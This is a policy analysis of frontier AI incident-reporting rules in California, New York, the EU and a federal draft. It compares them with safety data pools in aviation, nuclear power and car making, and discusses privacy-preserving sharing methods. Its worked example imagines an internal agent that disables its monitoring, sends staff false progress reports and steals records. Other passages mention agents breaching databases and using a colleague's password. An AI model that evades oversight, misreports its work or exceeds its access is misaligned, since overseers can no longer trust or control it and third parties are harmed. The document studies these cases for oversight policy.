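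The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The duty began in August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that enforcement starts a year later for models already on the market when the duty began.

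The table draws on an unofficial copy of California's law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). California's maximum penalty comes from BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, and the EU's from the AI Act itself.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
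|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
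| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Same as California | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
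| What other developers see | An anonymized yearly summary, first due in January 2027 | An anonymized yearly summary, first due in January 2028 | Nothing that the Act or the code requires |

Both state laws also give developers 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws require developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. They define "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident that hurts nobody qualifies only if it causes property damage on that scale or involves deception by a model. Deception counts only if the model misled its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and did so outside a test designed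 to provoke deception. Both laws also exclude any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, however capable.

The Hugging Face breach tested California's definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena had suspected as much. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

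The code calls for much more detail than the state forms. California's and New York's forms require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Under the code, a developer's first report describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events, and the developer's response. A final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, adds a root-cause analysis with the inputs and outputs involved, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as data on near misses.

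Under the code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights, but it is not entirely clear which breaches count. The AI Act's definitions take precedence over the code's, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. A company could therefore argue that a breach with no serious consequences doesn't qualify. Most large developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, so it must report under the Act without having accepted the code's deadlines.

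A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU for breaking its obligations, but only up to $1 million in California for failing to report an incident. A large company could easily lose more than $1 million in business by admitting to a serious failure. New York's penalty for failing to report applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller developers must also report.

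### Confidential reports and the other reasons for silence

California's and New York's AI laws exempt entire incident reports from public-records requests, and the developer doesn't have to prove that any part is a trade secret. By contrast, federal regulators publish most of each crash report for self-driving cars.

In the two-firm model, this removes most of k and x, the costs that come from rivals, but leaves l, the added liability. An exemption from public-records law doesn't ordinarily prevent a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy of a report in a lawsuit. New York's act creates no new right for private parties to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place. In the EU, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will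 hold in practice. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences California's reports will have.

Confidential reporting could therefore help distinguish companies' motives for staying silent. If inspectors later found that a company had hidden something it clearly had to report, fear of regulators, lawsuits or bad publicity would explain the silence better than fear of competitors. But the reporting triggers are so narrow that few such cases may arise.

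California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 and goes to the legislature and the governor. The state's public list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for links to the reports, so other developers should be able to read the summary. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had not reported incidents, or that the definition of an incident had not covered what happened.

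Anonymity will also be difficult with so few frontier developers. Suppose the office receives two reports in a year and one involves an agent that runs a company's internal research. Competitors may guess which company it came from based on one technical detail. The office can't include anything that would compromise a trade secret, so it may cut that detail, which could be the only part another safety team can use.

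New York's new office can get around this by making rules that require further reporting or publication, including information about what happened after an incident. It could, for example, require developers to publish a short lesson from each incident. Its yearly summary may also include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and other protected information.

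States could share more reports with each other. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's exemption would protect those reports from public records requests under New York law, but another state might have to rely on its own exemptions. The plan would share the reports with more governments but not with other developers.

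### Proposals to widen reporting

OpenAI and Governor Newsom now want California's AI safety rules to cover more. In August 2026 OpenAI said that the state should amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules after the summer's incidents, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

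OpenAI's request came a month after a breach that SB 53 did not cover. The request is some evidence that the company can tolerate more state oversight, though supporting a stronger law is also a good way to repair a reputation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

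New York's attorney general announced a unit on 17 November to enforce the RAISE Act, and the new state office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A bill introduced in the state senate in May would add third-party checks on whether developers comply.

No federal law specifically requires frontier developers to report AI incidents. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted AI law in August, on sexual images published without consent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would create a national reporting requirement.

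The draft defines an incident much more broadly than California does. It covers any unauthorized access to a model's weights, any loss of control and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, even if no one is injured. Taken literally, "any failure" could include every successful jailbreak, which would lead to a very large number of trivial reports. Developers would have 15 days to report to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and state attorneys general could choose to receive copies. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for each day of a violation.

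The draft also requires the Center to limit access to the reports and to produce an anonymized yearly summary from 2028. It exempts from FOIA requests information that developers share with the Center under the Center's general duties. Incident reports come under a separate section, so the exemption may not cover them. If it doesn't, developers would probably rely on Exemption 4, and the draft's promise of a confidential channel would strengthen their case after *Argus Leader*.

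### The objection that oversight endangers trade secrets

Under the draft, licensed private organizations would also audit developers, which makes the concern about trade secrets more serious. An auditor may need to see training methods and internal tests that no incident form requires. The EU's code already calls for developers to keep a detailed description of each model's architecture and evaluations, and to give it to the AI Office on request. A leak from an auditor or agency could expose several companies' trade secrets at once.

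xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned this concern into a constitutional claim in December 2025. It sued California over a separate law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law takes trade secrets without compensation. That law requires publication, however, so the argument applies much less well to a confidential report.

Regulators can reply that they already handle valuable secrets in other industries. Drug companies give the government manufacturing details that their competitors would want, and bank examiners read confidential loan files. The AI laws also let developers protect trade secrets in the documents they publish. In California and New York, a company that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's original bill would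 also have given the attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

This reply is convincing for state incident reports, since a date and a short plain statement reveal very little. It is less convincing for audits, because the field is small and people who inspect one developer may later work for another. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them misused a secret, but such moves make confidentiality harder to guarantee. Waiting periods between jobs would help, as would letting auditors inspect the most sensitive records only on the developer's premises.

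### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a large American developer finds that one of its internal agents has switched off part of its monitoring and sent staff false progress reports. The agent then used a leaked password to copy customer records from a supplier in Ireland. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs $3 million. The agent's model is sold in New York and the EU and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Engineers trace the behavior to a training task that rewarded agents for finishing jobs even when they hid errors. They also find 40 near misses.

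In this example, the developer decides within the same day that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It could reasonably have decided otherwise, in which case perhaps neither state would have heard about the incident. The example also assumes that the developer has signed the EU code and that the federal draft has become law in its current form.

| Rules | What the authority learns | What rivals learn | What the public learns |
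|---|---|---|---|
| California | By 16 February, that an internal agent deceived its developer, in a short statement | Perhaps one entry in an anonymized summary in January 2028 | The same as rivals |
| New York | The same facts, by 4 February | Perhaps one entry in a summary in January 2028, with any safety information the office adds | The same as rivals |
| EU | The harm and chain of events by 6 February; later, the faulty training task, the failed monitoring and the near misses | Nothing, unless the developer or an authority chooses to tell them | Nothing, with the same exception |
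| Federal draft | By 16 February, that the developer lost control of an agent, and why this counts as an incident | Perhaps one entry in a yearly summary | The same as rivals |

The AI Office would learn what caused the incident but would have no duty to warn other developers. The American authorities would have to produce yearly summaries, but their forms have no question about the cause. A rival using a similar training task might keep making the same mistake for years after three or four governments had heard about the incident.

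The public might hear of the incident sooner from the supplier. European data-protection law would probably require the supplier to notify a regulator within 72 hours, and to notify customers as well if the risk to them was high. Rivals would then know that an agent had stolen records, but they still wouldn't know why it had done so.

The developer could fill this gap with a sentence saying that its agents began hiding errors after a training task rewarded them for finishing by any means. Another developer could use that sentence to check its own training within days. A cautious lawyer might call it a trade secret because it reveals something about the developer's training, but it would not reveal the task, the transcripts or the fix.

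If the agent had stolen the records without deceiving its developer, neither state would require a report. The EU probably would, because of the breach and the exposed personal data, and so would the federal draft, because the developer had lost control of the agent.

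## Safety data pools run by neutral bodies in aviation, nuclear power and car making

A government that receives an AI incident report may never pass the useful information on to other developers. Aviation, nuclear power and car making have dealt with a similar problem by sending safety data to a neutral host, which shares the lessons. Four of these data pools have run for years, and their hosts differ greatly in how much they ask contributors to reveal.

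### Reports from pilots to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for telling other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

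The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an aircraft owners' and pilots' association. The airline pilots' union said the regulator could not be the recipient and proposed NASA. In April 1976 NASA took over with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so the move to NASA may not be the only reason reports began to arrive.

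Individuals, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, describe unsafe events and hazards in their own words. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, removes all identifying details from the record and destroys the original. Anyone can search the database of finished records. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it.

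In return, the reporter gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

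A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and promised to correct them.

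The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it also depends on the amount of air traffic. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistic based only on how often people report something.

This kind of immunity would be less useful to an AI developer's employees. Pilots fear losing a certificate that the FAA controls, but AI engineers have no license to lose and are more likely to worry about being fired, as three OpenAI safety researchers were in October 2026. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation, but only if they report to certain officials or to people inside the company, so a report to a neutral host might not qualify. Still, individual reporting would make it harder for a company to contribute only its harmless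 incidents, because its managers would no longer decide what to send.

### Airline data held by MITRE

Airlines contribute recorded flight data and their employees' internal safety reports to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the FAA started in 2007. Each airline removes its name and its crew's names before sending the data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government.

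A board of officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis by ASIAS, the U.S. program that pools aviation safety data. Participants receive the results and benchmarks for comparing their own safety records with the industry's, according to ASIAS. Federal law exempts the voluntary submissions from public-records requests, and the FAA generally can't use the flight recordings to punish an airline or a pilot.

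Nearly every large airline joined the FAA's safety data sharing system. The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General's 2013 audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, found that membership had grown from 11 airlines to 44, which operated 95% of the relevant flights. By September 2020, the system had 41 members, which operated 99% of flights (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021).

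The airlines contributed less than their membership suggested, however. In 2013, 39 of the 44 member airlines submitted employee reports, but only 24 submitted flight recordings, which covered about 41% of flights. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its recordings because it lacked the maintenance staff to download them. Some older aircraft couldn't make suitable recordings. Cost and equipment explain these gaps better than competitive fear does, since the same airlines were willing to share reports of their employees' mistakes.

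One ASIAS study examined unnecessary terrain warnings in Northern California, and its findings helped identify other places where pilots often got them. It is harder to tell how many accidents the pool has prevented. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but most of that decline came before ASIAS existed. An earlier partnership between government and industry, from which ASIAS grew, was partly responsible for the drop.

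### Peer review of nuclear plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) demands much more of its contributors. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Plants report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO, which sends the lessons to the other members. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants inspects each plant and interviews its workers. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

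The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't hide plants' identities from its members. It has shown the ratings to chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can also raise a member's premiums. Members get no immunity from the regulator. Their main protection is that INPO keeps its reviews from the public.

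Nuclear companies have a strong reason to accept such scrutiny. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them *Hostages of Each Other* in the title of his 1994 book about INPO. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. A serious accident could also turn the public against every plant.

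Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO began. But regulation also tightened over that period, and utilities had financial reasons to keep plants running. Peer pressure sometimes failed, too. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board, and the company's top executives left.

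Most nuclear utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so one could help another without losing customers. Oil companies do compete, and when the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill recommended a safety body like the nuclear industry's for offshore drilling, it warned that worries about revealing proprietary information to competitors might make it harder to set up. The commission wanted the body to be independent of the industry's lobbying organization, but the industry created its safety center inside that organization.

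### Driver-assistance data from rival carmakers

Carmakers compete for customers, so the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a closer comparison with AI. Carmakers and NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, formed it in 2018 on the model of ASIAS, again with MITRE as host. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, 13 carmakers have contributed data, and the participants sell about 90% of new vehicles in the United States.

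For the main studies, each carmaker gave MITRE a list of individual vehicles, showing which driver-assistance features each vehicle had, when the company built and sold it, and whether it went to a private buyer or a fleet. NHTSA and the Michigan State Police authorized the use of police crash reports, which MITRE matched to the listed vehicles by vehicle identification number. The carmakers didn't have to submit crash recordings or explain why a system had failed.

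MITRE knows which carmaker made each vehicle, but the published results combine the carmakers' data. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) covers a type of vehicle only if at least three carmakers supplied models of that type. Each carmaker can compare its own vehicles with the combined result. All participants must agree on every decision, NHTSA has one vote like any other participant, and members can leave at any time. The government pays the full cost.

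The studies don't require data on how far each car has driven, because they compare crashes that a feature should prevent with crashes that it shouldn't affect. Suppose that among cars without automatic braking, 100 run into the vehicle in front for every 100 that are hit from behind. If only 51 run into the vehicle in front for every 100 hit from behind among cars with automatic braking, the estimated reduction is 49%. The estimate would be too high if automatic braking also made a car more likely to be hit from behind. But when researchers used actual mileage and data transmitted by the cars, they found a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% using the usual method.

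The table gives the main findings on automatic braking from F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* (2022); MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025); PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025); and the 2026 study. The size of the first sample is inferred from MITRE's statement that the second study added 51 million vehicles.

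| Study | Sample | Finding on automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | About 47 million vehicles | 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and 53% fewer with injuries, when combined with collision warnings |
| January 2025 | 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes | Reduction of 46% in model years 2015–2017 and 52% in 2021–2023 |
| November 2025 | 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles, from the same 98 million | 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and 55.3% fewer with moderate or worse injuries |
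| August 2026 | 495,253 front-to-rear crashes | Equipped vehicles overrepresented in crashes with older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads |

Some results were unflattering. Vehicles that only warned drivers about leaving their lane did not have significantly fewer of the crashes the warning should prevent, while those that also steered back into the lane had 5.3% fewer. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced injury crashes with them by only 8.5%. None of the studies had a way to determine whether a feature was switched on at the time of the crash.

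The August 2026 study came closest to sharing failure modes. It looked for conditions in which an unusually large share of the crashed vehicles had the relevant feature, which may mean that the feature works less well in those conditions. Besides the findings on automatic braking, it found that pedestrian braking may need work around teenagers, and lane assistance on some wide roads. These associations don't prove a cause, but every carmaker now knows which conditions to investigate, and none had to admit that its own system performed poorly.

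### Why carmakers joined, and who stayed out

PARTS succeeded largely because it asked for data that reveals little. A rival can learn which features a car has from a sales brochure, and the police already hold the crash reports. In the two-firm model, this makes both the leak of design knowledge (x) and the added liability (l) small. Combining the results limits the rival's commercial gain (k), because it can't advertise that another company's brakes performed worst. The carmakers also stood to gain, because no single company has enough crashes of each kind to measure rare effects, and proof that automatic braking works helps to sell cars.

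Even so, membership grew gradually. Ford and Hyundai first supplied data for the January 2025 study, and two of the 11 members at the time didn't contribute to the August 2026 study. NHTSA lists Tesla as a contributor, but Tesla wasn't among the nine companies in that study. Tesla still withholds the narratives of its driver-assistance crashes from the public, so its participation suggests that a company can be willing to share which features its cars have while keeping secret why they crash.

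Waymo and Zoox are not members of PARTS. The partnership currently admits only carmakers, which may exclude Waymo because it installs its system in vehicles that other companies build. Zoox makes its own vehicle and might qualify. But PARTS studies only driver assistance, so their absence doesn't prove that they refused to share data. In early 2025 NHTSA said the partnership would "one day" look at automated driving systems, but its current description of future work mentions only "emerging safety technologies".

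General Motors contributed to PARTS while it owned Cruise, and Hyundai contributes while it owns Motional. Neither parent company objects to pooling safety data in general, so the type of data seems to matter more than the company's attitude. PARTS is good evidence that competitors will pool facts about their products and let a neutral host work out how well those products perform, but weak evidence that they would pool records of how a system fails and how engineers fix it, which Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees wanted to protect.

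### Industry centers for cyber threats

Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, through which companies warn one another about hackers. Carmakers founded Auto-ISAC in 2015. That year, two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Members, which include parts suppliers, can report threats and vulnerabilities anonymously, and the center's analysts pass the reports on. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Auto-ISAC doesn't publish how much each member contributes.

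Figures from a related exchange run by the Department of Homeland Security suggest that contributions can be very uneven. The exchange automatically distributes indicators of cyberattacks, such as malicious internet addresses. In 2018, about two years after it opened, roughly 190 organizations outside the federal government were receiving data from it, but only six were sending any. Some of the six may have been passing on reports from many companies. The department's inspector general later found that the volume of shared indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing. Companies in the exchange had legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that alone did not persuade most of them to contribute.

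The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office were to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a senior official at CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no known completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). IT-ISAC, the information-technology industry's own center, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing centers to avoid splitting the same warnings among more groups, a position an existing center could be expected to take.

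Companies and the White House have set up other channels. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model through a consortium called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Singh, writing in ProMarket, thinks that the consortium could break antitrust law and that a government-supervised AI-ISAC could make such private groups unnecessary. In July 2026, the White House created a group for AI developers and essential services to share software vulnerabilities found by AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

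The government's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026), but adopted no rule. CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without the agency (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The 2015 Act, which Congress extended again in September, is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

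Even a finished AI-ISAC would probably leave the largest gap open, because it is planned to cover security threats. Like the Forum's agreement, it would have little scope for cases in which a model misbehaves without an attacker.

### How frontier AI compares

Companies in the successful pools stood to lose little business if their rivals became safer. Airlines rarely advertise that they crash less than others, and nuclear utilities had few rivals. Carmakers do advertise safety, but PARTS avoids the problem by pooling only data that reveals little to competitors. AI developers are in a harder position than these industries. Anthropic uses safety as a selling point, and the work that stops an agent from hiding its errors also makes the agent more useful to customers. An AI pool could copy PARTS by collecting plain facts, such as which safeguards each model had, and leaving out training methods.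 It would also need an outside record of failures to match with those facts, as PARTS has in police reports, but no such record exists for AI.

AI developers suffer somewhat from each other's accidents. Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules for the industry after incidents at only a few companies. But a customer who loses faith in one developer can move to another, and no law makes developers pay for a rival's disaster. Legislators could change this by requiring the largest developers to insure one another against catastrophic losses, as reactor owners do. In the two-firm model, this would increase g, the benefit a firm gets from a safer rival. With the earlier figures, g would have to rise from 1.5 to more than 4 before each firm would share regardless of what the other did. That is a large increase, and an insurer would also have to price risks that have very little history.

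Each pool also had a regulator behind it that could act if the industry didn't. INPO's criticism carried more weight because the NRC had shut down Peach Bottom, and airlines knew that the FAA could ground them. American AI developers face much weaker pressure, because their reporting duties are narrow and the fines are small. The EU's fines are much larger, but its power to impose them is new.

Immunity would be hard to copy directly. NASA's system protects people who report near misses but excludes accidents. Under a similar rule for AI companies, a developer might get protection for the Mythos 5 agent whose malicious code a maintainer refused, but not for the one that entered a security vendor's database. That line seems reasonable, because the vendor should keep its right to sue, but it would give companies the least protection for the incidents others could learn the most from. INPO and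 PARTS work without formal immunity, so immunity may matter less when companies contribute than when individuals do.

The most obvious difference is the number of contributors. ASIAS can hide an airline among about 40 others, but the Forum has six members. An AI pool that adopted PARTS's rule of three and sorted incidents by cause could publish nothing about a failure that only one or two developers had reported. The withheld failures would include new kinds, which other developers most need to hear about. Smaller developers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI agents could enlarge the group, but a detailed report about an unreleased frontier model would still point to a handful of companies.

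INPO's example suggests that a small group can do without anonymity if its members accept being named to one another. AI developers have taken a small step in this direction by letting METR examine records of their models' misbehavior, but they did not see each other's files. An AI version of INPO would send a team that included a rival's engineers into the company. Reactor owners could accept such visits because a visiting engineer couldn't take their customers. An AI developer would probably insist on independent inspectors. That would protect its secrets, but their criticism would shame it less than criticism from its peers.

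### Failures that the public never hears about

Confidential pools can hide important failures from the people they might hurt. PARTS may have data that could help a buyer choose the car with the best automatic braking, but it publishes only combined results. INPO gave some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency keep them secret. A consumer group sued for the reports, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

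The FAA didn't let even its own inspectors use the confidential part of ASIAS to oversee airlines. In the 2013 audit, 216 of the 292 inspectors and analysts who knew of the system said that access to national trends would improve oversight. In 2009 the FAA had promised to provide trend data in 2010 for use in writing inspection guidance, but by 2013 it had postponed this to December 2015. In 2021 the auditors found that inspectors still had no access to the national trends.

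Defenders of confidentiality reply that the public loses nothing, because without it the records wouldn't reach anyone. Their best evidence is that the FAA received few reports when it collected them itself in 1975. Federal investigators also still publish their findings on plane crashes, whatever the airlines have told MITRE. And lessons can be published without names, as they are in NASA's searchable database.

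This reply justifies hiding who made a report, but not everything ASIAS withheld. National trends needn't identify any airline, so giving them to inspectors would have posed little risk to contributors. The reply also depends on the pool adding to compulsory reporting rather than replacing it. If AI developers could satisfy a legal duty by reporting incidents to a confidential host, the public would lose information that it now gets. California already keeps incident reports confidential, so the public would lose less there than in aviation, where it can read a full account of a crash. A pool for AI near misses would be easier to defend if the law also required developers to publish an account of any incident that caused serious harm.

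## Methods for pooling incident and evaluation data without exposing secrets

A neutral host can keep contributors' names from the public, but contributors still have to trust it with their records. Some of the car engineers whom Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed described arrangements that need less trust, which they called "untrusted collaborations." They thought companies would be more likely to join if nobody had to hand over data. One engineer's company was working on a model that could learn from several organizations' private recordings while each organization kept its own recordings.

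Sandhaus and colleagues argue that earlier tools for sharing driving data had difficulty gaining users because they didn't protect design knowledge. A method for pooling AI incidents would similarly have to hide how a developer trains and monitors its models.

Most of these methods are still proposals in AI, but they already have users in other fields, including companies that compete with one another. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a ranking with contributions from more than 20 experts, places trusted systems for sharing incidents and threats second in importance.

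### Sharing the situation without the logs

A company can describe the situation in which its system failed while keeping the recordings private. Sandhaus and colleagues propose shared virtual platforms where each company could run its own software through crash-prone road scenarios. For example, Tesla's report of a robotaxi that touched a metal chain has enough detail for a rival to build a rough test. The rival could hang a simulated chain at several heights, vary the light and check whether its own car stops, without seeing any of Tesla's footage.

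Suppose an AI agent found that its password had expired and used one from a colleague's files. The developer could build a mock office network with an expired password, a second password in a file and a rule against using other people's accounts. It would share this network and a definition of failure, but keep the original transcript, its training methods and its model's failure rate private. Other developers could run the scenario a few hundred times and learn how often their own agents break the rule.

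AISI's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident was a scenario of this kind. Other developers' models behaved similarly in it, so a scenario based on one company's model can help other companies learn about theirs. But a government body built the simulation after the incident was public, so it doesn't show that companies would volunteer scenarios.

A reconstruction can leave out whatever caused the failure, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is in a simulation. The scenario also suggests that the contributor's system failed in that situation, which is one of the things the car engineers wanted to hide. A host could mix real cases with invented ones so that rivals couldn't tell them apart, but developers would then spend some time on problems nobody has had.

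### Removing names and delaying release

An organization that collects AI incident reports could remove identifying details from each written account, as NASA does with pilots' reports, and release the account only after the model involved is out of date. Readers would learn what happened, ideally without being able to tell who reported it.

This protects a pilot much better than it would protect one of the six developers in the Frontier Model Forum. Each member knows which reports are its own, so any other report must come from one of five companies. If the report describes an agent built into office software, perhaps only two of those companies fit. Transcripts are even easier to recognize, because models have characteristic ways of writing and each company's agents use their own tools and command formats. The host could paraphrase the transcript, but a safety team may need the exact words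 to see the model's stated reasons for its actions.

Removing a company's name from a report may also fail to protect what the company most wants to keep secret. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when institutions work together, the sensitive fact is often an institution's participation, strategy or technical capability rather than a single record. For example, an anonymous report about an agent that ran experiments unsupervised for a week would reveal to every developer that a competitor had such an agent.

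Delaying a report makes its design details less valuable to rivals, but leaves those rivals exposed to the same flaw in the meantime. The host could send a one-sentence warning immediately and the full account six months later. Delay reduces liability much less, since the account could still help a plaintiff.

Limiting who can read a report is more reliable in such a small group. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers publish high-level summaries of how they govern their internal models and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Doing the same with incidents would protect the source well, but rivals would learn only what the summary contained.

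### Adding up counts in secret

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from private numbers without showing them to anyone. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) describes a version in which each computer holds only fragments of the data, which reveal nothing by themselves.

Suppose developers A, B, C and D had 3, 0, 7 and 2 incidents. Each splits its count into four random shares that add up to the count *modulo 100*, which means keeping only the last two digits of the sum. Developer A picks 41, 17 and 88 at random, then chooses 57 as the last share because the four add up to 203, which ends in 03. It keeps the first share and sends one of the remaining three to each of the other developers. They do the same with their own counts.

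| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 41 | 17 | 88 | 57 | 3 |
| B's count | 62 | 9 | 74 | 55 | 0 |
| C's count | 23 | 96 | 30 | 58 | 7 |
| D's count | 85 | 44 | 12 | 61 | 2 |
| What each developer announces | 11 | 66 | 4 | 31 | 12 |

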